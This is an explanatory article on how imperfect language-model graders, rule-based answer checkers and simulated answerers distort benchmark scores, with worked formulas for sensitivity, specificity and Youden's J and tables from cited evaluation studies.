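# Measurement error from weak language-model graders, answer checkers and simulated answerers

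## Graders, answer checkers and answerers in an evaluation

Researchers measure what a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can do by giving it a set of problems, marking its responses and reporting the share that were right. One evaluation can produce tens of thousands of responses, so people seldom mark them themselves. A program or a second language model that is cheaper to run does the marking, and both make mistakes. Suppose a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with answers) records the answer to one problem as 0.5, and the model correctly answers 1/2. The two are equal, but a checker that compares strings of characters may find a mismatch, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors. The response is then marked wrong, and anyone who sees only the score will take it for a failure of reasoning.

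### From problem to score

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) traces several of them from statement to verdict. In one, the water in a conical flask is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it stands on its tip, and the problem asks for the height of the cone. The tested model, whose ability the evaluation is meant to measure, was OpenAI's GPT-5. It was instructed to put its final answer in a box, a typesetting command that software can easily find, and it gave (3 + √93)/6 inches. The reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, is 1/2 + √93/6.

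The two answers are the same number. Omni-Judge, a low-cost model trained to mark answers for Omni-MATH, returned "incorrect", attributing this to a mistake in handling the equations. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, rewrote 1/2 as 3/6 and returned "correct". The score is the average of such verdicts over all the problems.

A second model can be used at every step except the final averaging. GPT-4o reformatted the problems that Omni-MATH took from an online forum, so a model had processed some of the problem statements before any test began. In an interactive test, the tested model starts with part of the problem and another model supplies the rest on request. If the tested model splits a problem into smaller ones, yet another model may answer those. Either a pattern search or a model can extract the final answer and compare it with the reference answer; GPT-5 mini has done both in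 one reply. Some pipelines then add a second check. In the one that *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes, an exact match against a list of accepted answers settles most search questions, and a language model checks only the answers that failed to match, in case they were right but phrased differently.

### Kinds of grader

A grader, also called a verifier or a judge, is any program or model that marks a response right or wrong or gives it a score. An answer checker is a grader that compares a final answer with a reference answer.

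The oldest kind of answer checker uses rules. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes how it extracts a piece of text, normalises it (by stripping spaces, for instance) and compares it with the reference under some notion of equivalence, such as identical characters, numbers within a set tolerance, or equality under symbolic algebra. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes the advantage that anyone can read such rules as code and see why the checker gave its verdict. But the rules cover only the forms their programmer foresaw. Xin tested two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, and both rejected a correctly typeset one-half because a full stop came after it.

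A language model can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the model receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. The grader does not have to solve the problem, but recognising that two answers are equivalent can still be hard. Equivalence depends on the question and the scoring criterion as well as on the two answers. For example, 3.14 may be acceptable as a rough estimate of π but not when the question asks for the exact value.

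Some graders get no reference answer. For this case, *VerifyBench* (2025) uses a prompt that gives the model a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and asks it to analyse both and finish with a yes or a no. This grader needs enough skill to tell good mathematics from bad. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that language models without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while those that rely on references alone inherit the references' omissions. For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the submitted code against a set of tests instead of comparing answers, but it can still accept wrong code or reject correct code.

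### Models that supply information

An answerer marks nothing. It supplies information to the tested model during the test, in one of three roles:

- An oracle replies to questions about something hidden from the tested model. In the Twenty Questions game that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a small model knows the hidden object and replies "yes", "no" or "pass".
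- A simulated user plays the person whom the tested model is supposed to help. In τ-bench, a customer-service test that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines, a model plays an airline or shop customer, and a program then checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state.
- A sub-question answerer handles the smaller questions into which a strategy has split a larger one. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, have a main model break up a research question, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters look up each part, and a third model write the final answer from the reports.

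Errors in these roles affect the result before the grader sees anything. Suppose the hidden object is a penguin and the oracle says that it cannot swim. The tested model rightly rules out penguins, guesses an ostrich and loses. The grader correctly marks the guess wrong. Huang and colleagues note that, with simulated users and free-form replies, a failure may come from a bad question, an uninformative reply, or a reply that matches nothing in the task.

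### Why the cheap model gets the job

Evaluations use weak models in these roles mainly because the roles require so many calls. Ballon and colleagues used two graders to mark five models' answers to 4,181 problems, which required 41,810 verdicts. A game of Twenty Questions can require twenty replies from the answerer before there is a guess to mark.

The price per call matters when an evaluation needs many grader calls. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade long video, reports that one pass over the same 630 pairs costs $82.21 with Gemini-3.1-Pro, $9.11 with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and $1.69 with a small model on rented hardware. Testing each change to the set-up requires another pass. Grading can even cost more than the work being graded. In a file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), 1,802 grader calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

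Speed and repeatability are also reasons to use weaker graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes rule-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, model-based graders as more flexible but non-deterministic, and human graders as the gold standard but slow and expensive. It recommends rule-based graders where they are adequate, model-based graders where they are not, and people to check the model-based graders. An evaluator can also keep a fixed copy of a small open model, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one. Keeping a fixed copy does not make its verdicts stable, however. *Beyond Leaderboards* found that one grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. A stable verdict can also be wrong, as when the string-matching checker rejects the correct answer 1/2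 every time.

### Counting a grader's errors

To count a grader's errors, an evaluator needs a reference to compare its verdicts with. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human judgement as the truth and estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the grader have marked. Here is an invented calibration set of 100 responses, each with a human label (a careful human verdict).

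| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by human label | 48 | 12 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Wrong by human label | 2 (false positives) | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts. The raw score, the share of responses the grader accepted, is 50%, although 60% were correct. Three further numbers describe the grader:

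- Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of correct responses that it accepts: 48/60 = 0.80.
- Specificity, written q0, is the share of wrong responses that it rejects: 38/40 = 0.95.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75.

J is also the gap between the rates at which a grader accepts correct and wrong responses, which are 80% and 5% for this grader. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything has q1 = 1 and q0 = 0, so its J is 0, and it gives every model a raw score of 100%. A grader that tosses a coin also has a J of 0. A negative J would mean that the grader accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

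Agreement with the human labels is a poor substitute for these numbers. The grader in the table agrees with people on 86 of 100 responses, but that figure doesn't show that 12 of its 14 errors run in one direction. Agreement is even more misleading when the tested model is weak. If only 10 of 100 responses are correct, a grader that rejects everything reaches 90% agreement even though its J is 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report q0, q1 and J with their results.

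Published false-negative figures are also hard to compare because some are shares of the correct responses and others are shares of the rejected ones. The 12 false negatives are 20% of the correct responses but 24% of the rejected ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. This share of rejections does not give the grader's sensitivity, which also depends on how many correct responses the grader accepted.

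### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with the same error rates can do different kinds of harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) study graders as a source of reward in training. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question and the response. They deliberately built graders with systematic errors, including one that rejects correct answers containing a certain typesetting mark and another that rejects correct answers written in English.

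Systematic errors also occur when nobody introduces them deliberately. Xin tested a checker that accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference answer. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because 0.01% of the reference is then at least 1. Its false-positive rate on these answers averaged 16%, although the rate was 0% in the lower range and 100% in the upper range.

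Random errors do not necessarily cancel out. If the grader in the table rejects a fifth of correct responses by chance, the score is still too low, and adding more problems will not correct it. As long as J is above zero and the error rates are the same for both models, the better of two models still has the higher expected score, although the gap between them shrinks.

Systematic errors can distort a comparison between models because they can affect one model and not another. They can depend on the form of the answer, as with the fractions above, and on the difficulty of the problem. Ballon and colleagues found that Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest. Language models also tend to favour their own output, so *Beyond Leaderboards* suggests using a grader from a different model family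 when comparing vendors. Averaging the scores of several graders helps, but it doesn't remove errors they all share.

### When the benchmark is wrong

A grader can follow its instructions and still fail a correct response because the reference answer is wrong. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs. GPT-5 described an infinite family, and GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the reference as correct, marked it wrong. GPT-5 was right, and the reference is incomplete. It omits (9, 2), for instance, which satisfies the condition because 17 divides 85. Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer, but for a bad reason.

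This is a dataset error. In a table of human labels it looks like any other false negative, so labellers should also record the cause. It needs a different remedy because a better grader would not have helped here, and one that follows its instructions more closely will reproduce the mistake more reliably. Ballon and colleagues sampled 100 cases in which their two graders disagreed and found such faults in 14, of which 11 were wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 were badly posed problems.

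Unsolvable problems are another form of dataset error. In the original Omni-MATH, one problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but there is no figure. GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and Omni-Judge marked this as incorrect. GPT-5 replied similarly to 28 problems with missing images, and GPT-5 mini rejected all 28.

Grader errors and dataset errors often occur together. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, partly because the grader penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The dataset also had faults, since some task descriptions were ambiguous and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive software framework around the model, the score was 95%. The 53-point rise is the combined effect of these changes, so it doesn't measure the effect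 of the strict number check alone.

### Whose score it is

On the cleaned version of Omni-MATH, Gemini 3 Pro scores 89.9% when GPT-5 mini grades the answers and 83.4% when Omni-Judge does. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 86.9% and 87.0% respectively. Of the five models tested, Gemini therefore ranks first with GPT-5 mini as the grader and Kimi ranks first with Omni-Judge, although the problems and responses are the same. Ballon and colleagues conclude that a benchmark result is specific to a combination of dataset, model and judge. Naming the grader may still not be enough to specify how the answers were graded. The two configurations of Math-Verify that Xin compared gave different verdicts on 49.9% of pairs of equal answers, so Xin wants reports to state the version and extraction settings too.

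The score in an interactive test can also depend on the answerer, the model that plays the user. When *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only that model, the tested agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

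## How far an imperfect grader can move a score

Three numbers determine a model's average raw score: its true accuracy and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Write t for the true accuracy, the share of responses that really are correct. The grader accepts a share q1 of the correct responses, which adds q1·t to the score. It also accepts a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, which adds (1 − q0)(1 − t). The raw score p is the sum:

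p = q1·t + (1 − q0)(1 − t)

Take a grader with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95, and a model that answers 600 of 1,000 problems correctly. On average the grader accepts 540 of the 600 correct responses and 20 of the 400 wrong ones, so the raw score is 56%.

The formula holds for any model, even if the errors aren't random, as long as q1 and q0 are the rates for that model's own responses. An evaluator who knows both rates can estimate t by solving the formula for it. The formula covers only errors in marking, not an answerer's errors, which can build up over many questions before there is a response to mark.

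### Ceiling, floor and shrinking gaps

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (1 − q0) + J·t, a straight line that runs from a floor of 1 − q0 at t = 0 to a ceiling of q1 at t = 1. With the grader above, a model that gets everything wrong scores 5% and a perfect model scores 90%.

These are averages, and individual results vary by chance. If the grader's errors are independent, a perfect model's score on 1,000 problems will usually fall within two points of 90%. A score of 95% would mean the estimate of q1 is too low for that model.

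The slope of the line is J, here 0.85. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a grader a "linear filter" because it multiplies every true difference between models by J. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 85.75% and 81.5%, so the 5-point gap between them shrinks to 4.25 points.

This seemingly small loss makes the gap much harder to detect, because the gap is smaller and both scores have moved closer to 50%, where chance variation is larger. If the two models answer separate samples of problems, the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many problems to tell them apart as with a perfect grader.

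A grader that agrees with people more often can still shrink the measured gap between two models more. Collot and colleagues compare two graders that look for safety violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. The first has an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, and the second has an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61. If two models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, the first grader will show a gap of 4.9 points and the second a gap of 6.1.

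### Why weak models gain and strong models lose

The grader with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95 produces these average scores:

| True accuracy | Raw score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 20% | 22% | +2 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | −4 |
| 80% | 73% | −7 |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

A weak model gives mostly wrong answers, so the grader has many chances to accept one by mistake and few chances to reject a correct one. A strong model gives mostly correct answers, and the chances are the other way round. The two errors cancel when (1 − q0)(1 − t) equals (1 − q1)t, which happens at

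t = (1 − q0)/((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

This grader's errors cancel out when the true accuracy is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Out of 1,000 responses at that accuracy, the grader rejects about 33 correct ones and accepts about 33 wrong ones. The score is right even though about 67 verdicts are wrong, so a total that matches the human total is weak evidence that the grader is accurate.

The true accuracy at which a grader's errors cancel depends on the balance between its two error rates. Lee and colleagues give the example of a more lenient grader, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, whose errors cancel at 75%. It overstates the score of every model with a true accuracy below 75%. For a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, the cancelling point is zero, so if it rejects any correct answers, it can only understate scores.

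The distortion can be far larger than in these examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* used two language models to grade answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key shows which answers are correct. The graders saw the tested model's reasoning without its final answer letter and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option.

On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 86% of the correct responses from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, but also 72% of the wrong ones. The model's true accuracy was 33%, but its raw score was 72%. On engineering questions, a different grader, Gemma 4 31B, accepted only 48% of the same model's correct responses and 11% of its wrong ones, so a true accuracy of 39% became a raw score of 24%. The grader's two kinds of error would cancel at a true accuracy of about 84% on the law questions and 17% on the engineering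 questions, so both scores moved in the direction the formula predicts.

Hiding the answer letter made the graders' task harder than comparing an answer with a reference. It also means that rejecting bad reasoning could count as a false negative if the answer letter was correct. An ordinary answer checker should therefore do better than these two graders.

### How a ranking reverses

Shrinking alone leaves two models in the right order, but the order can reverse once q1 or q0 differs between them.

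Suppose two models, A and B, are graded with the same q0 of 0.95. Model A has a true accuracy of 92%, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct answers. Model B has a true accuracy of 90%, and the grader accepts 95% of its correct answers, perhaps because B writes them in a form that the grader parses more easily.

- A scores 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 83.2%.
- B scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86.0%.

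The worse model, B, leads by almost three points. It would still lead with a much smaller difference in sensitivity. If the grader accepted 92% of B's correct answers, B would score 83.3%, which is still higher than the better model's score. Near the top of the scale, one point of sensitivity moves the score about as much as one point of true accuracy, so an evaluator who wants to separate two strong models has to know that the grader's sensitivity is almost the same for both.

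Mistral Large, used as a grader, reversed the ranking of two small open models on the biology questions in the MMLU-Pro experiment. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, but their raw scores were 69.9% and 82.6%. The grader's specificity was low for both models, but the main difference was in its sensitivity. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses and only 74.6% of Gemma's. The 95% confidence interval for the raw gap ran from about 8 to 17 points in Qwen's favour, so the usual significance test would have supported the wrong conclusion. Gemma 4 31B, as the grader, also scored Qwen higher, by 78.2% to 66.7%, although it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

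Smaller distortions appear in preference tests, where the score is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Lee and colleagues tested whether language-model graders would rank six models in the same order as users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They repeated the test on 100 random selections of the data, each containing 90% of the comparisons, so the results are far from independent. Rankings based on raw verdicts matched the users' exact order 86 times for GPT-4.1, 7 times for Claude Haiku 4.5 and never for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's rankings were still close, with one pair out of fifteen in the wrong order on average.

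Repairing a benchmark can also change how models rank. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the flawed questions were revised, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*. In a separate check of the first 100 questions, people judged about 30% invalid, and 93.3% of those had grading problems, such as a checker that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". The rest were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. The revision covered several kinds of flaws, so the change in rank doesn't measure the effect of grading alone.

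### Why a longer test does not help

Adding problems to a test reduces the variation that comes from the choice of problems, but it does not reduce the difference between p and t. The standard error of a raw score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of problems, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

Consider a model with a true accuracy of 90% and the grader with q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95, which gives an average score of 81.5%. If the observed score equals that average, the intervals are:

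| Problems | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% to 92% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 79% to 84% | No |
| 10,000 | 81% to 82% | No |

A longer test narrows the interval around the wrong number, so the long tests' intervals exclude the true accuracy, while the short test's interval is wide enough to include it. Lee and colleagues checked this in simulation with their lenient grader, using 1,000 test items and 21 values of true accuracy from 0% to 100%, with 10,000 repetitions of each. At all but a few of those values, the interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, whereas a valid 95% interval would have contained it 95% of the time.

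This also happens when a grader compares responses in pairs. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built sets of 30 answers out of true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some of them. Exactly five answers in each set contained only true statements. They ranked the answers by how many comparisons each won and counted how many of those five ranked at the top.

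With Llama-3.1-8B as the grader, the top five included half of them on average, and more comparisons did not help. The added clauses work like a fixed bonus. If a plain answer is better than an elaborated one by less than the bonus, the elaborated one ranks higher, and more comparisons only make that wrong order more certain.

### Benchmarks that level off below 100%

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed in practice, which can be well below 100%. With the grader above, models with true accuracies of 96%, 98% and 100% score 86.6%, 88.3% and 90%. Someone who sees only the scores might conclude that a tenth of the problems are too hard for current models, even though the third model solved them all.

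The rejected responses also change in character as models improve. Here is what the same grader rejects on a test of 2,000 problems:

| True accuracy | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses rejected | Correct share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| 90% | 180 | 190 | 49% |
| 95% | 190 | 95 | 67% |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The grader's error rates are the same in every row. Most of the answers it rejects are wrong when the model's true accuracy is 60%, but at 95%, two out of three are correct. This also makes progress look slower, because going from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers but reduces rejections only from 370 to 285, or 23%. The calculation assumes that q1 stays at 0.90 as the model improves. If the grader rejects more correct answers on hard problems, q1 falls as the model starts to solve them, and the measured score levels off sooner.

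A plateau in scores can come from the models' errors or from errors in grading, and the scores alone don't show which. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% as the three best scores for September 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. With a perfect grader, models would get such scores if they answered about one question in twenty wrong. Nearly perfect models would also get them if one in twenty of their correct answers was marked wrong, either because the reference answer was wrong or because the grader made a mistake.

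Wrong reference answers lower the ceiling further. If a share e of the problems have them, and the grader rejects every correct response to those problems, the ceiling is (1 − e)·q1. With e = 0.05 and q1 = 0.95 on the other problems, a perfect model would score about 90%.

Faulty problems can raise scores as well as lower them, so subtracting their share from 100% doesn't reliably give the highest possible score. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Subtraction would put the ceiling at 70%, yet the best pass rate was already 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject working code because they demand details the instructions never mention. Others have tests that check too little and so accept incomplete code. An audit has to count the two kinds of fault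 separately, because the first lowers the ceiling and the second raises the floor.

The estimated error rate can determine whether a plateau in scores looks like a limit of reasoning. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. After subtracting that 10%, it concluded that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, so the models must have seemed unable to solve about 30% before the subtraction.

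An update in June 2026 then addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. That share is larger than the 30% that had looked out of reach, so faulty problems alone could have accounted for all of that 30%. This would be true only if enough of them were among the problems the models had failed to solve.

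## Choosing and combining answer checkers

A grader's error rates set the floor and ceiling of a benchmark's scores, and the evaluator can change both. The options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are a stricter answer format, rule-based checking, a small model with a reference answer, a stronger model, and combinations of these.

### Constraining the answer

Many false negatives start with a question that leaves the form of the answer open. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) shows a trigonometry problem that asks for an angle. The tested model answered 45°, and a rule-based checker rejected the response because the reference answer was π/4. If the problem had asked for radians, the checker would not have needed to convert units. An evaluator can also specify the rounding, the order of a list and where the final answer should appear.

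The checker must be able to read the format the evaluator asks for. When Xin gave boxed answers to four configurations of rule-based checkers, they accepted between 0% and 75.1% of them, because not all of the checkers are meant to extract an answer from its box. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

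With multiple-choice questions, the checker only has to compare letters, but a model can also get answers right by guessing or by working backwards from the options. If there are four options, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random will score about 70%. When the checker requires a strict format, a model that solves a problem but doesn't follow the format gets no credit. An evaluator who wants to measure reasoning should count those responses separately.

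### Rules

Rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each problem. GPT-4o labelled the responses by comparing them with the reference answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Three widely used checkers then marked the responses from one strong open model. The researchers repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance.

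| Checker | Correct answers accepted, mathematics (average) | Correct answers accepted, general science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 47% |

Of the responses that these checkers accepted, at least 99% were correct in mathematics and at least 98% in science. This share is called precision. It differs from specificity, which is the share of wrong responses that a checker rejects. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct and a checker accepts 704 of those 800. At 99% precision, it also accepts about 7.1 of the 200 wrong responses, or 3.6%, so its specificity is 96.4%.

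Math-Verify's low sensitivity distorts scores much more. A perfect model that wrote its science answers in the same variety of forms would score about 47% under it.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit of 226,000 rejected responses that Gupta and Joshi cite. The researchers generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept those that contained a boxed answer but failed Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker. Two language models marked these again and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

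This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all responses. The problems produced about a million responses, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 780,000. Even if all of those were correct, its sensitivity was no higher than 780/(780 + 87), or 90%. That fits the 86% to 93% in the table, so the two studies agree much better than you would expect from their headline figures.

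They also found that the most common cause of these false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. In Xin's audit, by contrast, 93% of failures by Math-Verify's default configuration came from whitespace and punctuation. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their value, rather than using models' responses, so every rejection is certain to be an error. About half of the rewrites given to this checker changed only whitespace or punctuation, and models don't produce such variants in the same proportions, so the 93% depends partly on the choice of tests. Still, the audit found a fault that a programmer can fix in a few lines of code.

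The four configurations in that audit accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. The two lowest figures are for Math-Verify with different extraction settings. The checker that accepted 87.3% never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. A pipeline that records a crash as "incorrect" counts a software failure as a reasoning failure, so the evaluator should log missing verdicts separately and send those answers to another checker.

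### What a reference answer does for a model

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has a correct reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,200 responses to 160 finance questions that professionals wrote for the study and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Three people labelled each response, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear verdict.

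Five models then graded the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one. The same models had taken the test, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader could answer from those it could not. The table shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

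| Grader | Reference | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | Human-written | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Its own answer | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human-written | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, a grader has to solve the problem before it can mark the answer, and when the problem is too hard for it, its verdicts are close to chance. With a correct reference, it only has to compare two answers, which a weak model can often do. On the questions that each grader could not answer, the small Qwen model with a reference agreed with people far better than GPT-4o did without one. On the questions they could answer, the difference was within the margin of error. Both models date from 2024. Newer graders can solve more problems,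 but evaluators also set harder ones, so some questions will still be beyond the grader's ability.

The reference has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues also gave graders references that people had edited to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with an irrelevant reference from another question. The graders rejected many correct responses because they differed from the faulty reference, although graders sometimes identified the mistake and did not follow the reference.

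Faulty references are common enough to matter. The researchers checked 40 of the GPT-4-written references that came with MT-Bench and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15. People can confirm model-written references instead of writing every one themselves. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed gave an agreement of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

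*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar gain on a set of 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.645 when the grader had no help to 0.919 when it had the reference answer, so Youden's J rose from 0.29 to 0.84. Part of this gain was easy to achieve because the correct answers in that test repeated the reference.

References are less useful when a question has many good answers. In the same work, a reference summary led the grader to object to correct sentences in other summaries, although the effect was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* gives clearer evidence from factual questions. In 624 answers, grading against references produced 5 false positives and 66 false negatives, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 correct answers that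 the references did not cover, graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong, and the grader may need another source of facts to check the answer.

### Small models with a reference

When answers are short and a correct reference exists, a small model can check them about as well as rules can, and sometimes better. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested several models and the rules on the same mathematics responses from four datasets.

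| Checker | Parameters | Correct answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | none | 88–95% | 98.8–99.9% |
| xVerify | 0.5 billion | 89–98% | 97.5–99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 88–96% | 95.2–99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 88–95% | 97.9–99.7% |
| general-verifier | 1.5 billion | 96–98% | 98.0–99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 72–78% | 94.8–99.1% |

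Model size explains little of the difference in sensitivity. The two Qwen2.5 models accept almost the same share of correct answers, although the larger one accepts fewer wrong ones. Training matters more, because xVerify and general-verifier were built to check answers. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before giving its verdict, and the researchers suggest that small models can overthink simple comparisons.

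Small models do worse when the verdict requires finer judgement. For *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect, and two models did the same using the reference answers. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same verdict, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the people on 280 answers and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 277. When the three verdicts were kept separate, Llama agreed on 179 and Claude on 227. A small model may therefore be good enough to detect a wrong answer but not to decide whether an answer is complete.

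Writing style can also affect a small grader. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models as graders on matched pairs of answers. The most affected model's false-negative rate was 5 points higher when the answer had the linguistic features of a non-native or dialect speaker. An evaluator who compares models with different writing styles should check for such a gap, because it can reverse a ranking.

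### Why published error rates disagree

Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Those rates give the rules a J of 0.90 and the model a J of 0.50. They would produce these scores:

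| True accuracy | Score from the rules | Score from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |

At 80% the language model's score is closer to the truth, but only because its two kinds of error partly cancel. The language model shrinks the 30-point gap between the two tested models to 15 points, while the rules shrink it to 27.

This grader did far worse than the small models in the previous table, and comparisons of the same checker across studies show that such figures depend heavily on the test. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems from a benchmark of hard-to-verify answers. The benchmark's makers selected many of the problems because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them.

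| Checker | Responses | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Four mathematics datasets (Huang, Zeng and colleagues) | 88–95% |
| Math-Verify | General science (Huang, Zeng and colleagues) | 47% |
| Math-Verify | Hard-to-verify mathematics (Tao and colleagues) | 39% |
| Math-Verify | Equivalent rewrites (Xin) | 54% or 80%, depending on settings |
| general-verifier | Four mathematics datasets (Huang, Zeng and colleagues) | 96–98% |
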